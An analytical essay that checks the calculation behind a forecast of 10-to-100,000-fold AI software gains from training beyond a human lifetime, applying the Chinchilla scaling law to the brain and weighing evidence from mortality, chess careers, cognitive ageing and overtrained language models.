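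Developers pay for compute to train a model and again each time someone uses it. Running a network takes about 2N FLOP per token, so a network half the size takes half as much compute to run. Developers can make a network smaller than the balanced size and compensate with extra data. The table shows what this would require at the scale discussed above, calculated from the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use. All three networks should perform equally well.

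| Network | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token in use (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 1.3e22 | 1.2e10 |
| Half the size | 2.9 billion | 900 billion | 1.6e22 | 5.8e9 |
| A quarter of the size | 1.5 billion | 4.3 trillion | 3.8e22 | 2.9e9 |

The half-size network needs 2.4 times as much data and 21% more training compute. Its compute savings in use offset the extra training compute after about 460 billion tokens, not much more than the balanced network is trained on. The quarter-size network needs nearly three times the training compute and takes about 2.8 trillion tokens in use to offset the extra. No amount of data would be enough for a network smaller than about a tenth of the balanced size.

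Patel and Han say that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. Olmo 7B was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens, or about 870 per parameter, which is more than 40 times the usual recommendation of 20. A smaller model starts saving compute before release, because in reinforcement learning a model has to produce huge numbers of practice answers, and each one takes less compute with a smaller network.

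Longer training of this kind lowers training efficiency and raises efficiency in use. The half-size network has an efficiency multiplier of 0.83 for training and 2 for running. But when an improvement lets a model be trained with less compute, both usually rise. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model of given ability by a factor of two to four. Balanced training would give the lower figure, since a fourfold cut in training compute halves both the data and the network.

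The compute needed to run a model matters for a software intelligence explosion because the less each AI researcher needs, the more of them a developer can run on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or gets an equally useful improvement of another kind. By that measure, the half-size network is a full doubling of software. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would still need 21% more compute for training, which it could get by running fewer experiments or by letting the training run last about a fifth longer.

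## The calculation behind the 10-to-100,000-fold gain

Davidson and Houlden base their case for longer training on a rule of thumb that developers get the most from a language model's training budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter. If the brain's 1e14 synapses count as parameters, the rule would call for 2e15 data points. A person who receives one data point a second gets 1e9 in thirty years, so receiving two million times as many would take about 60 million years.

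If the rule applies to brains, a network that size is too large for only thirty years of learning. A developer could then get the same performance with far less compute by training a much smaller network on somewhat more data. Davidson and Houlden estimate the saving at 4.5 OOMs, or about 30,000-fold, in an appendix and give a range of 10-fold to 100,000-fold in the main text. The appendix omits the intermediate steps, so the brain figures below, apart from the 4.5, are reconstructed from published formulas and do not appear in the paper.

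### The Chinchilla law

The formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's final error from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

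L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. A loss of 2.94, for instance, means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a guess among 19 equally likely tokens.

The constant E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate it at 1.69. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The exponents determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. With these values, ten times as many parameters reduce the second term by a factor of 2.2, and ten times as much data reduces the third by a factor of 1.9.

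A larger network reduces only the second term, so it can't make up for a serious shortage of data. Both terms shrink more and more slowly, so every budget has a best split between size and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

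### A small network with the brain's loss

With N = 1e14 and D = 1e9, the size term is 406.4 / 57,500 = 0.007 and the data term is 410.7 / 331 = 1.24. The brain's predicted loss is therefore

1.69 + 0.007 + 1.24 ≈ 2.94.

Almost all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. According to the formula, a network with a thousandth of the brain's parameters, trained on the same thirty years of data, would need a thousandth of the compute and have a loss of 3.00, only slightly higher than the brain's.

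The next step is to find the cheapest network with a loss of 2.94. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a 1% larger network costs the same as 1% more data. At the cheapest combination, both must also reduce the loss by the same amount, because otherwise the developer could save compute by moving some of it from one to the other. This gives the condition

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The two terms must still add up to the brain's avoidable loss of 1.247. Together these conditions put the size term at 0.563 and the data term at 0.684. Solving for N and D gives about 255 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens, so training takes

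6 × 2.55e8 × 8.4e9 ≈ 1.3e19 FLOP.

That is about 47,000 times less than the 6e23 FLOP that the same formula gives for the brain, a saving of 4.7 OOMs.

The small network gets 8.4 times as much data as a person, which is about 250 years' worth at one data point a second, not thousands of years. The saving comes from the network having 390,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Training on the extra data takes more compute, but the network could not be so small without it.

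### Four sets of coefficients

Davidson and Houlden first read the saving off a graph, which suggested more than 5 OOMs. Tamay Besiroglu then wrote code to calculate it properly and got 4.5. The difference between 4.5 and 4.7 is probably due to rounding. The unrounded exponents are 0.3392 and 0.2849, and with those the saving comes to 4.54 OOMs. (The graph also places the brain at 1e24 FLOP, where 6ND gives 6e23, which adds another 0.2.)

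In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) had already found problems with the coefficients themselves. They recovered data on about 240 of the original training runs from a published graph, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these data badly. Rounding β to 0.28 raised the data term by about 13% for a typical run, and the fitting program had stopped before finding the best values. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required around 600,000 training runs.

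The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The corrected formula implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used and with the ratio they chose for Chinchilla. Their original formula implied about 70. The correction changes the result for the brain very little. The equivalent network that takes the least compute to train now has 290 million parameters and is trained on 7 billion tokens, and the saving is still 4.7 OOMs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted another set of coefficients to runs on a different collection of web text, and these give a saving of 4.6 OOMs.

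The agreement supports the arithmetic, but all of these coefficients describe Transformers learning from text. Even among language models, the best split between data and network size varies. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that models that do not generate text strictly from left to right need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, with correspondingly smaller networks. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. If changes this modest can move the optimum severalfold, the brain's optimum could be very far from 20 tokens per parameter.

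### Changing the number of data points

The assumption of one data point per second affects the result much more than the choice of coefficients. The table shows the results for other rates, using the published coefficients and keeping the brain at 1e14 parameters.

| Data points in thirty years | Predicted loss | Parameters of the cheapest equivalent | Tokens for the cheapest equivalent | Saving in compute | Saving in OOMs |
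|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e9 | 2.94 | 255 million | 8.4 billion | 47,000-fold | 4.7 |
| 1e10 | 2.35 | 1.7 billion | 82 billion | 7,300-fold | 3.9 |
| 1e11 | 2.04 | 11 billion | 790 billion | 1,200-fold | 3.1 |
| 1e12 | 1.88 | 68 billion | 7.4 trillion | 200-fold | 2.3 |
| 1e14 | 1.75 | 2.3 trillion | 530 trillion | 8-fold | 0.9 |
| 1e16 | 1.71 | 44 trillion | 19,000 trillion | 1.2-fold | 0.1 |

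Every tenfold increase in the number of data points reduces the saving by about 0.8 OOMs, until the brain is close to the best split and little is left to save. A count based on how fast the quickest neurons fire gives up to 1e12 data points and a saving of 2.3 OOMs. If every bit from the senses counts as a data point, the brain is almost exactly at the best split. With the corrected coefficients, the saving falls slightly faster, to 3.7 OOMs at 1e10 data points and 2.7 at 1e11.

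The table also assumes that the brain's compute rises along with its data, which makes the savings larger. By the formula, a brain that puts 1e10 data points through all its synapses uses 6e24 FLOP. The usual lifetime estimate is 1e24, and it doesn't depend on what counts as a data point. If compute stays at 1e24, the saving is about 1,200-fold with 1e10 data points and only 19-fold with 1e11. With 1e12, there would be no saving, because the small network would need three times as much compute as the brain.

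A higher synapse count has the opposite effect. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 1e15 synapses, the saving rises to 5.7 OOMs, because the formula includes the compute for ten times as many parameters but almost none of their benefit.

### A model that ought to match a person

Models very close to the calculated one already exist. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained a family of language models according to the Chinchilla rule. One has 256 million parameters and was trained on 5.1 billion tokens, using 1.3e19 FLOP by their count. If the Chinchilla law applied to people, a thirty-year-old would perform about as well as this model.

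The model performs about as well as guessing on some tests that people find easy. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible of four endings to a short description, such as one of a woman with a bucket and a dog running around to avoid a bath. People get more than 95% right, while the model got 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two things a pronoun refers to, it got 51%, against 50% for guessing. On PIQA, a two-choice test of practical knowledge about physical objects, it got 61%, while people get about 95%.

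The comparison still fails with a higher count of data points. With 1e11 data points, the brain's equivalent would have 11 billion parameters. The largest model from Dey and colleagues has 13 billion and got 51% on HellaSwag, though it trained on only a third as much text as the table calls for. The Chinchilla law with these coefficients clearly does not describe how the brain learns. Even if the brain is badly undertrained, it gets much more from its data than is possible under the law.

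One problem is that loss on text is a poor measure of human ability. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make more than 18,000 guesses at the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time. A model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, did no better than the rest.

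Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated people's loss indirectly, from their judgments of how likely one token was compared with another. People did worse than a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This part of the study is weaker, because people are bad at stating precise probabilities and some found the scoring confusing. Still, judged only by loss on text, a network of 255 million parameters might well be a fair match for a person. But the forecast is about research, and a network that size can't match a researcher. A person can write a sensible paragraph without knowing how common each possible next word is, while a language model uses much of its capacity to estimate this.

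The calculation also applies the law far outside the range of the experiments. The small network, with 255 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens, is well within the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. The brain would be some 6,000 times larger than their largest network, with a fifth of the data that their shortest runs used. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main analysis because the losses were unexpectedly high. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, compared with 0.00001 for the brain. If the same pattern holds at the brain's ratio, a Transformer as large as the brain would do even worse on 1e9 tokens than the law predicts, and the calculated saving would be too small, but the runs provide no evidence about an actual brain.

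Later work gives mixed support to the law as a description of language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the original results and found that the advice on splitting a budget held up. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions of loss got worse the further it was extrapolated to more compute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines the effects of size and data differently. On one full set of training runs, its errors in extrapolating to larger networks were about a third as large as the Chinchilla law's. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, concludes that choices about the formula, the training setup and the fitting method can change the results significantly. These findings matter little to a developer choosing between 20 and 30 tokens per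 parameter, but the brain calculation depends on using the law to predict an actual loss at a ratio nobody has tested, which is much harder.

### Less compute or a better result

Better software can give a developer the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. Davidson and Houlden call the first direction downward and the second upward, and they intend their estimates to describe upward gains. Downward gains may run out sooner, since nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses in a single pass through its network.

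The 4.5 OOMs in the appendix are a downward gain. The calculation holds the brain's loss fixed and finds the least compute that could achieve it. An upward calculation would hold compute fixed at 6e23 FLOP and find the lowest possible loss. Under the Chinchilla law, the optimum is then 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, for a loss of 1.93. At one data point a second, 3 trillion tokens are more than 90,000 years of experience, so this version does involve training far beyond a human lifetime.

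To state the improvement from 2.94 to 1.93 as an efficiency multiplier, a forecaster has to work out how much compute the brain's method would need to reach 1.93. The answer depends on how the extra compute is spent:

- If the brain stays the same size and only lives longer, it needs about 400 times as much data, or 12,000 years of learning. Compute also rises 400-fold, so the gain is 2.6 OOMs.
- If size and lifetime grow in proportion, each has to grow about 360-fold. Compute rises 130,000-fold, and the gain is 5.1 OOMs.
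- If the brain only gets larger, it never reaches 1.93, because the data term alone keeps its loss above 2.93. The gain has no finite value.

With the corrected coefficients, the first two figures become 2.3 and 4.6 OOMs.

The figure of 2.6 best fits the usual picture, in which a developer has something like an artificial brain and trains it for thousands of years. It also measures only what the smaller network saves compared with that plan. The figure of 5.1 compares the smaller network with a much worse plan, in which the developer keeps building larger brains and never corrects the shortage of data.

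A third baseline is balanced training itself, which is closer to what AI developers do. By that standard, a brain's thirty years count as 1.3e19 FLOP of effective compute, because a balanced network needs that much to match them. The best network for the brain's compute budget counts as the full 6e23 FLOP, so the upward gain is 4.7 OOMs, the same as the downward one. Davidson and Houlden convert their OOMs into years of progress using the recent growth of effective compute in AI training, so this baseline is arguably the right one for their purpose. If so, the mismatch between their stated aim and their appendix matters little. But they never say which baseline they mean, and the gain would be about a hundred times smaller if measured against a brain that simply lives longer.

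The upward calculation also leads to an absurd conclusion about people. With the corrected coefficients, the best network for 6e23 FLOP has 74 billion parameters and is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This almost exactly matches Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022 with about that much compute. According to the law, a person would have to study for more than 6,000 years to do as well as Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla was nowhere near able to replace a researcher, although it averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, then a record.

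### What is left of the estimate

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best split for the brain might be completely different from the best split for language models, but they still think it very plausible that the brain is significantly undertrained.

The weaker claim, that some other split between size and experience would probably give the same ability with less compute, does not depend on the Chinchilla coefficients. It needs only two reasonable assumptions: that a learner benefits from both size and experience, with diminishing returns to each, and that the brain's mix of the two was not chosen to save computation. These assumptions alone don't show how much less compute another split would use.

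The same formula can give a rough idea of how much the answer might change if the brain learns more efficiently than a Transformer. Suppose the brain learns as much from one data point as a Transformer does from 100 tokens, and a developer has copied its learning method. Thirty years of data then have the same effect as 1e11 tokens, and the third row of the table gives the saving from a better split as 3.1 OOMs. The brain's compute stays at 6e23 FLOP because it still processes only 1e9 data points. If each data point is worth 100,000 tokens, the saving is about eightfold.

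A 100,000-fold advantage is close to the ratio of tokens in DeepSeek's training data to words a child hears or reads, although much of that gap may reflect the breadth of what the model learns. The better the brain is at learning from little data, the less a short life limits it, and the less a developer gains by copying its method and training for longer. Some of the evidence that humans learn remarkably well from little data is therefore also evidence against a large gain from training beyond a human lifetime.

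By this calculation, the gain could be from about 8-fold to 47,000-fold, close to the published range of 10-fold to 100,000-fold. Davidson and Houlden do not explain how they chose the lower end, so the match may be a coincidence. The range is a better summary than the 4.5 OOMs alone, because that figure is specific to Transformers. The upper end of the range roughly corresponds to the brain being a Transformer that receives one data point a second, and the failure of the 256-million-parameter model is strong evidence against that. Values near 100,000 therefore deserve much less weight than values in the tens, hundreds or low thousands.

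The tenfold minimum may also be too high, because the calculation doesn't rule out that the brain is already close to the best split for its own way of learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even for language models, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Nobody has measured the corresponding ratio for a learner that acts in the world, chooses what to look at and has to become good at research.

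## Whether a short life holds back human learning

If the brain is undertrained, something must have kept evolution from training it for longer. Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested in a 2023 interview with Patel that the obstacle was the risk of death, because an animal that spends longer learning is more likely to die before it can use what it has learned. A developer who trains a machine for longer only has to spend more money.

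### The price of staying alive to learn

Shulman gave the example of a small mammal or lizard with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If it took thirty months to learn instead of three, he said, the expected benefit would fall by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, because 99.9% of the animals would die before they finished. By contrast, ten times as much machine training costs only about ten times as much.

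The calculation is correct if "every few months" means every three. Thirty months then contain ten halvings, and one newborn in 1,024 survives to that age. But half the newborns would die before three months even without the extension, so the extension itself adds nine halvings and reduces the number of survivors 512-fold. This factor depends heavily on the death rate. It is about 108 with a halving every four months, and 134 million with a halving every month, as Patel paraphrased the example. These differences don't affect the argument, which requires only that the resources needed for longer learning grow exponentially for the animal and roughly in proportion for the machine.

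People die at a much lower rate than lizards. If an adult has a 1% chance of dying each year, extending learning from 30 to 60 years loses about 26% of the learners, which is a real reduction but far smaller than a thousandfold one. Extending it to 3,000 years leaves only one learner in several trillion.

A simple model shows how selection could stop at thirty years while learning still had plenty to offer. Let the value of t years of learning grow as t^0.3, and let a fraction h of learners die each year. The expected payoff is then roughly

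t^0.3 × e^(−ht),

which is highest at t = 0.3/h, or 30 years if h is 1%. (The exponent of 0.3 is there to make the answer come out at thirty.) In this model, another thirty years would make a survivor 23% more capable, and 3,000 years would make them four times as capable. Mortality is therefore compatible with large unused gains from learning, though the model assumes those gains and can't show that they exist.

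Shulman went further, saying that by the Chinchilla rule, a brain of human size would ideally get "many millions of years of education". He didn't show his calculation, but the claim fits a figure of about 60 million years, the time it would take to receive 20 data points per synapse at one data point a second. With the brain kept at full size, this training would take about 1.2e30 FLOP, two million times what the same formula gives for a human lifetime. Almost all of that would be extra compute, which is not a software improvement.

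### A longer childhood or a larger brain

A related argument from 2022 is that doubling the length of childhood is probably a greater burden on an animal than doubling the size of its brain, while a developer pays the same to train a model for twice as long as to train one twice as large. If so, evolution should have produced brains that are larger, relative to their experience, than a developer would choose.

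The Chinchilla law can turn this into a rough estimate. Selection should lengthen childhood until a further 1% costs as much as it brings in, and enlarge the brain until the same is true of size. The ratio of the two costs then equals the ratio of the two benefits, which the law supplies:

cost ratio = (β × data term) / (α × size term).

For a brain with 1e14 synapses and 1e9 data points, the ratio is about 145. The table shows how much compute the best split would save at this ratio and at smaller ones.

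| Cost of a 1% longer childhood, relative to a 1% larger brain | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 6-fold |
| 10 | 30-fold |
| 30 | 500-fold |
| 145 | 47,000-fold |

These savings depend only on the law's two exponents, so calculating them doesn't require deciding what counts as a data point. The calculation does assume that evolution found the best compromise and that the exponents for language models also apply to brains.

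The true ratio for people is unknown, but 145 looks far too high. Shulman puts the brain's share of the body's energy at 20%, so a 1% larger brain needs about 0.2% more energy. A 1% longer childhood delays adulthood by about ten weeks, which is 0.8% of a reproductive life of 25 years, and adds perhaps 0.2% to the risk of dying before adulthood. If reproduction falls in proportion to spare energy, the ratio is about 5 and the saving about sixfold. Famine or difficult births would make a large brain a greater disadvantage and lower the ratio, while the burden on parents of feeding a child for longer would raise it.

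The evolution of the human brain is also evidence against the extreme figure. Shulman notes that the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Under the Chinchilla law, with thirty years of data at one data point a second, tripling the brain's size reduces the loss by about 0.003, from 2.94. That much extra tissue would hardly have evolved for almost no benefit, so size must help real brains more than the law predicts. Childhood also lengthened as the brain grew, which suggests that each made the other more useful.

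Shulman attributes this growth to language and technology, which let people learn much more per minute than other animals. They also let people draw on more experience than fits in one lifetime. A thirty-year-old scholar has read the results of several thousand years of other people's experience. Larger connected populations seem to have advanced faster for this reason, while people in isolated Tasmania lost some of their fishing techniques. An AI system trained for thousands of years would therefore repeat some work whose results people already inherit in condensed form.

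### What decades of practice do for people

In the same interview, Shulman said that nobody has a thousand years of experience with TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, and that anyone who did would earn millions of dollars a year. Nobody can test that directly, but if people are badly short of training time, they should still be improving when their careers end.

A short life mostly does not hold back learning in chess players. *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared about 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 professional games, played between 1890 and 2014, with the best moves according to a chess program. The games covered the careers of world champions and their opponents. According to Analytics India Magazine, performance rose steeply until the early twenties, then levelled off, peaking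 at about 35 and declining after 45. The dozen years of professional play between the early twenties and the peak therefore added little. In later generations the whole curve shifted towards younger ages, so players reached their best sooner. Strittmatter and colleagues think this could reflect greater experience, perhaps thanks to digital training.

The shape of the practice curve matters even more for very long training. *Playing off the curve* followed chess players' ratings over ten years of tournaments and found that an exponential curve fitted better than a power law. Suppose a player closes half the gap to their personal ceiling between the first year and the tenth. On an exponential curve, about 0.05% of the gap would remain after a century, so further practice would bring almost no improvement. On a power law, a quarter would remain after a century and an eighth after a thousand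 years. But many players made substantial progress only after their first few years of tournaments, which neither curve predicts, so ten years of ratings are a poor basis for predicting the results of a thousand years of practice.

Differences between people also suggest that skill depends on more than training time. *Checkmate to deliberate practice* gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who dominated chess as world champion although the ten players ranked below him had had time for an average of at least 6.6 more years of practice.

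Experts also spend only part of their available time practising. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* reports that international performers typically accumulate 3,000 to 40,000 hours before reaching their best, often between the ages of 15 and 40. A person is awake for about 175,000 hours in thirty years, so someone who did nothing else could practise at least four times as much as even the most practised of these performers, without living any longer. Davidson and Houlden count the gain from a narrower focus separately, so a forecaster should not count it again under longer training.

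### Different abilities, different peaks

Chess requires both knowledge and quick calculation, which change differently with age. *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (2015), by Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine, combined results from 48,537 online participants with the published norms for standard IQ and memory tests. Processing speed peaked in the late teens or early twenties and working memory around thirty, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Smarter by the minute, sort of* (2015). The ability to read other people's emotions peaked between 40 and 50, and vocabulary kept growing until 65 or 70.

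The exact ages vary with the test. *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, which uses recent norms for a widely used IQ test, puts the peak for verbal comprehension at 45 to 54, with little change until the early seventies. Both results compare people of different ages at one time, so differences in schooling between generations could distort them. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* avoided this problem by following 14,389 adults over time. It found that abilities such as attention and executive function began to fall in the early thirties, while memory declined significantly only after 50. Individuals varied widely around these averages.

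Vocabulary is the best evidence that a short life limits how much people learn. If people are still learning new words after sixty years, they would presumably learn more with more time. But language models already have plenty of this kind of knowledge, and it isn't obviously what researchers lack.

Language learning shows a different limit, the age at which a person starts. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, studied 669,498 native and non-native speakers of English. They fitted a model that separated current age, age at first exposure and years of experience, and found that the ability to learn grammar stayed strong until 17.4 years and then dropped. MIT News' *Cognitive scientists define critical period for learning language* reports that adults can still learn a language well, but that those who start late do not reach the level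 of a native speaker. Many late starters use the language for decades, which is evidence against the idea that experience is all they need.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), doubts that children have any special ability for learning languages. Gwern argues that an adult who studies for hours a day in full immersion won't need 18 years to become fluent, and that children do better mainly because they keep at it and don't mind embarrassment. Adults do make faster progress at first, as *A comprehensive multi-method neuroimaging approach to disentangle developmental effects and individual differences* notes, but children more often reach native level. Gwern offers no data on final ability, so the large study deserves more weight here, though it doesn't show why the drop occurs. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* accepts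 that early starters do better in the long run but questions whether this proves a biological cut-off.

### Time, plasticity or capacity

People might stop improving because they run out of time, because their brains lose plasticity (the ability to change with experience), or because their brains have no capacity left. An AI developer could overcome the first two limits by training a network for longer and keeping it adaptable. If capacity is the limit, training a brain-sized network for longer would add little, and a smaller network would do worse.

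The drop at age 17.4 looks like lost plasticity, but it also comes at about the age when many people leave school. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* found that performance on a set of cognitive tests peaked at 17 among people who stopped at high school and at 22 among those with a bachelor's degree. This may be because people who do well on such tests stay in education longer, but some of what looks like ageing could come from no longer having to learn.

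Even if people do lose plasticity with age, the cause might be that their lives are short. AI developers normally reduce the learning rate (the size of each change to the network) towards the end of training, on a schedule based on the length of the run. Evolution may have done something similar, with a burst of learning in youth followed by a long period of using the results. An artificial brain with a longer schedule could stay adaptable for longer, and the human peak at 35 would then be weak evidence of what it could reach.

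Gwern points out that people can lose much of their brain tissue, even a whole hemisphere, and still function well if the loss comes early in development. Among healthy people, brain size has only a modest effect on intelligence. These findings suggest that a brain has more capacity than thirty years of experience requires, as the undertraining argument predicts. But they support shrinking the network by about half, while the Chinchilla calculation shrinks it by a factor of 390,000.

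Large cuts in data also seem to do little harm. Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that deaf people have normal intelligence, and those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than usual. Perhaps people have somewhat larger brains and more data than they need, in which case neither brain size nor data tightly limits what an adult can do.

### Training supplied by evolution

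A person also starts with whatever evolution provided. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 article, describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues that shows how much people rely on earlier knowledge. The researchers altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects or tell which surfaces would support them. Hiding the main visual cues raised the time players needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many resorted to memorising moves. A similar change made little difference to a reinforcement learning system, which had no such knowledge to begin with.

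The experiment can't separate what the players inherited from what they learned in childhood. Gwern doubts that they inherited many ready-made skills. Some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling, and researchers have failed to show that the brain is full of inherited special-purpose modules. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives more importance to inherited drives such as curiosity, which direct a child towards useful experience. Signals similar to curiosity helped AI systems with Atari games in which rewards are rare.

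The more evolution contributed to the brain, the less undertrained it is. Useful drives and good initial wiring act like extra training data, so a brain after thirty years may be as well trained as an initially blank network after many more. A developer who copied only the brain's learning rule would then have to supply the drives and wiring, by hand or through a compute-intensive search, before longer training could improve on human performance.

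The same article agrees with Shulman that lifespan limited the brain's data and pushed evolution towards an enormous network with little experience. It calls this a terrible use of a fixed compute budget, but adds that evolution would also have developed learning methods suited to scarce data, which might gain less from much more experience than a language model does. In a reply, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that the account is coherent but rejects the comparison with a huge language model, because the brain learns continually, plans with a model of the world and has circuits that look nothing like a Transformer's. If Byrnes is right, or if the brain follows its own scaling law, as Patel believes, Shulman may still be right about the direction of the effect, but the exponents used to measure the gain do not hold.

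### A huge network with little data

Contrary to the undertraining argument, Gwern proposes that people may generalise so well because their brains have so many synapses relative to their experience. If so, a developer who corrected this imbalance in an AI system could lose that ability.

The idea builds on an effect called grokking. When researchers train a small network on arithmetic problems, it may first memorise every answer but fail on problems it hasn't seen. If they keep training it in a way that favours simpler solutions, it sometimes finds a general method much later and starts solving new problems. Gwern suspects that ordinary language models stay at something like the first stage, because they have so much data, and take such small steps, that a vast collection of memorised patterns is good enough. On this account, the brain can't store its experience that way, so it eventually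 finds simpler rules that apply more widely.

This would explain why people forget nearly all of their early childhood and can rarely memorise a page of text, while a language model can memorise a page after seeing it once. It would also explain why some savants can recite whole books but struggle to explain a proverb. Evolution could also tolerate years of poor performance in infants, because selection depends on how the adult turns out.

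To test the idea at full scale, Gwern would train a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall so that the network kept moving from its current solution to a better one. Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and nobody has run such an experiment. A smaller first test would check, using arithmetic, whether this training improves results on the hardest problems faster than standard training does.

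If Gwern is right, moving compute from network size to data could lower the loss on text, which can be reduced by memorising details, and still produce a worse researcher. But Gwern also expects that developers could shrink the finished network and then train it on as much data as they liked. Once a compute-intensive, brain-sized network had learned to generalise, the smaller version could still benefit from thousands of years of experience and would need little compute to process it.

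### What this implies for 10 and 100,000

The upper end of the published range can be right only if a slightly longer childhood reduced fitness about 190 times as much as a slightly larger brain did. Extra brain tissue must also have been nearly useless, although humans evolved three times as much of it as chimpanzees have. The chess results are some further evidence against the upper end, since a learner with a 100,000-fold gain still to come would probably not level off in its early twenties. Lost plasticity could explain that plateau, so the chess results are weaker evidence than the fact that humans evolved larger brains despite their drawbacks.

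A tenfold gain requires a cost ratio of only about 6, which is close to the rough estimate from energy and fertility. Ten therefore looks more like a reasonable central guess than a minimum. The gain could still be several hundredfold if long childhoods were especially dangerous for human ancestors, or there could be no gain at all if people generalise well because their brains are so large.

Davidson and Houlden estimated how far AI software could improve beyond the human brain by asking interviewees to guess the size of each gain and having others review the answers. They accept that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their model. Evidence from humans can reduce that uncertainty only so far, because people's brains age as they learn more over a long career, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

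## Whether very long training keeps paying for AI systems

AI systems don't age as people do, so developers can test very long training directly. Longer training gives the gain that Davidson and Houlden estimate only if the system's performance keeps rising throughout and the developer has enough data. With the compute of one human lifetime, the best split under the Chinchilla law is a network of 33 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 90 tokens per parameter. Developers already use far more tokens per parameter than that. Meta trained its Llama-3-8B model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

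### Returns far beyond 20 tokens per parameter

Extra data still helps at such ratios, but according to the Chinchilla law the benefit shrinks quickly if the network stays the same size. Training the 33-billion-parameter network for 100 times as long makes it perform as well as a balanced network trained with 27 times the original compute. Training it for 10,000 times as long is equivalent to only about a 100-fold increase in compute, and the network's small size limits the gain to about 180-fold, however long it trains.

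The law describes a model straight after its main training on text. Developers then fine-tune the model, for example to follow instructions, and very long main training can make the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its main training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. It performed about as well as a version trained on only 1.5 trillion.

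The harm appeared beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter.

All the OLMo-1B versions came from a single run in which the learning rate changed over time, which could have distorted the comparison. So Springer and colleagues trained separate small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The longer a model had trained, the more it was damaged by random parameter changes of a fixed size and by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. With large enough changes, the extra damage eventually outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Gentler fine-tuning reduced the damage but also limited what the model could learn from it.

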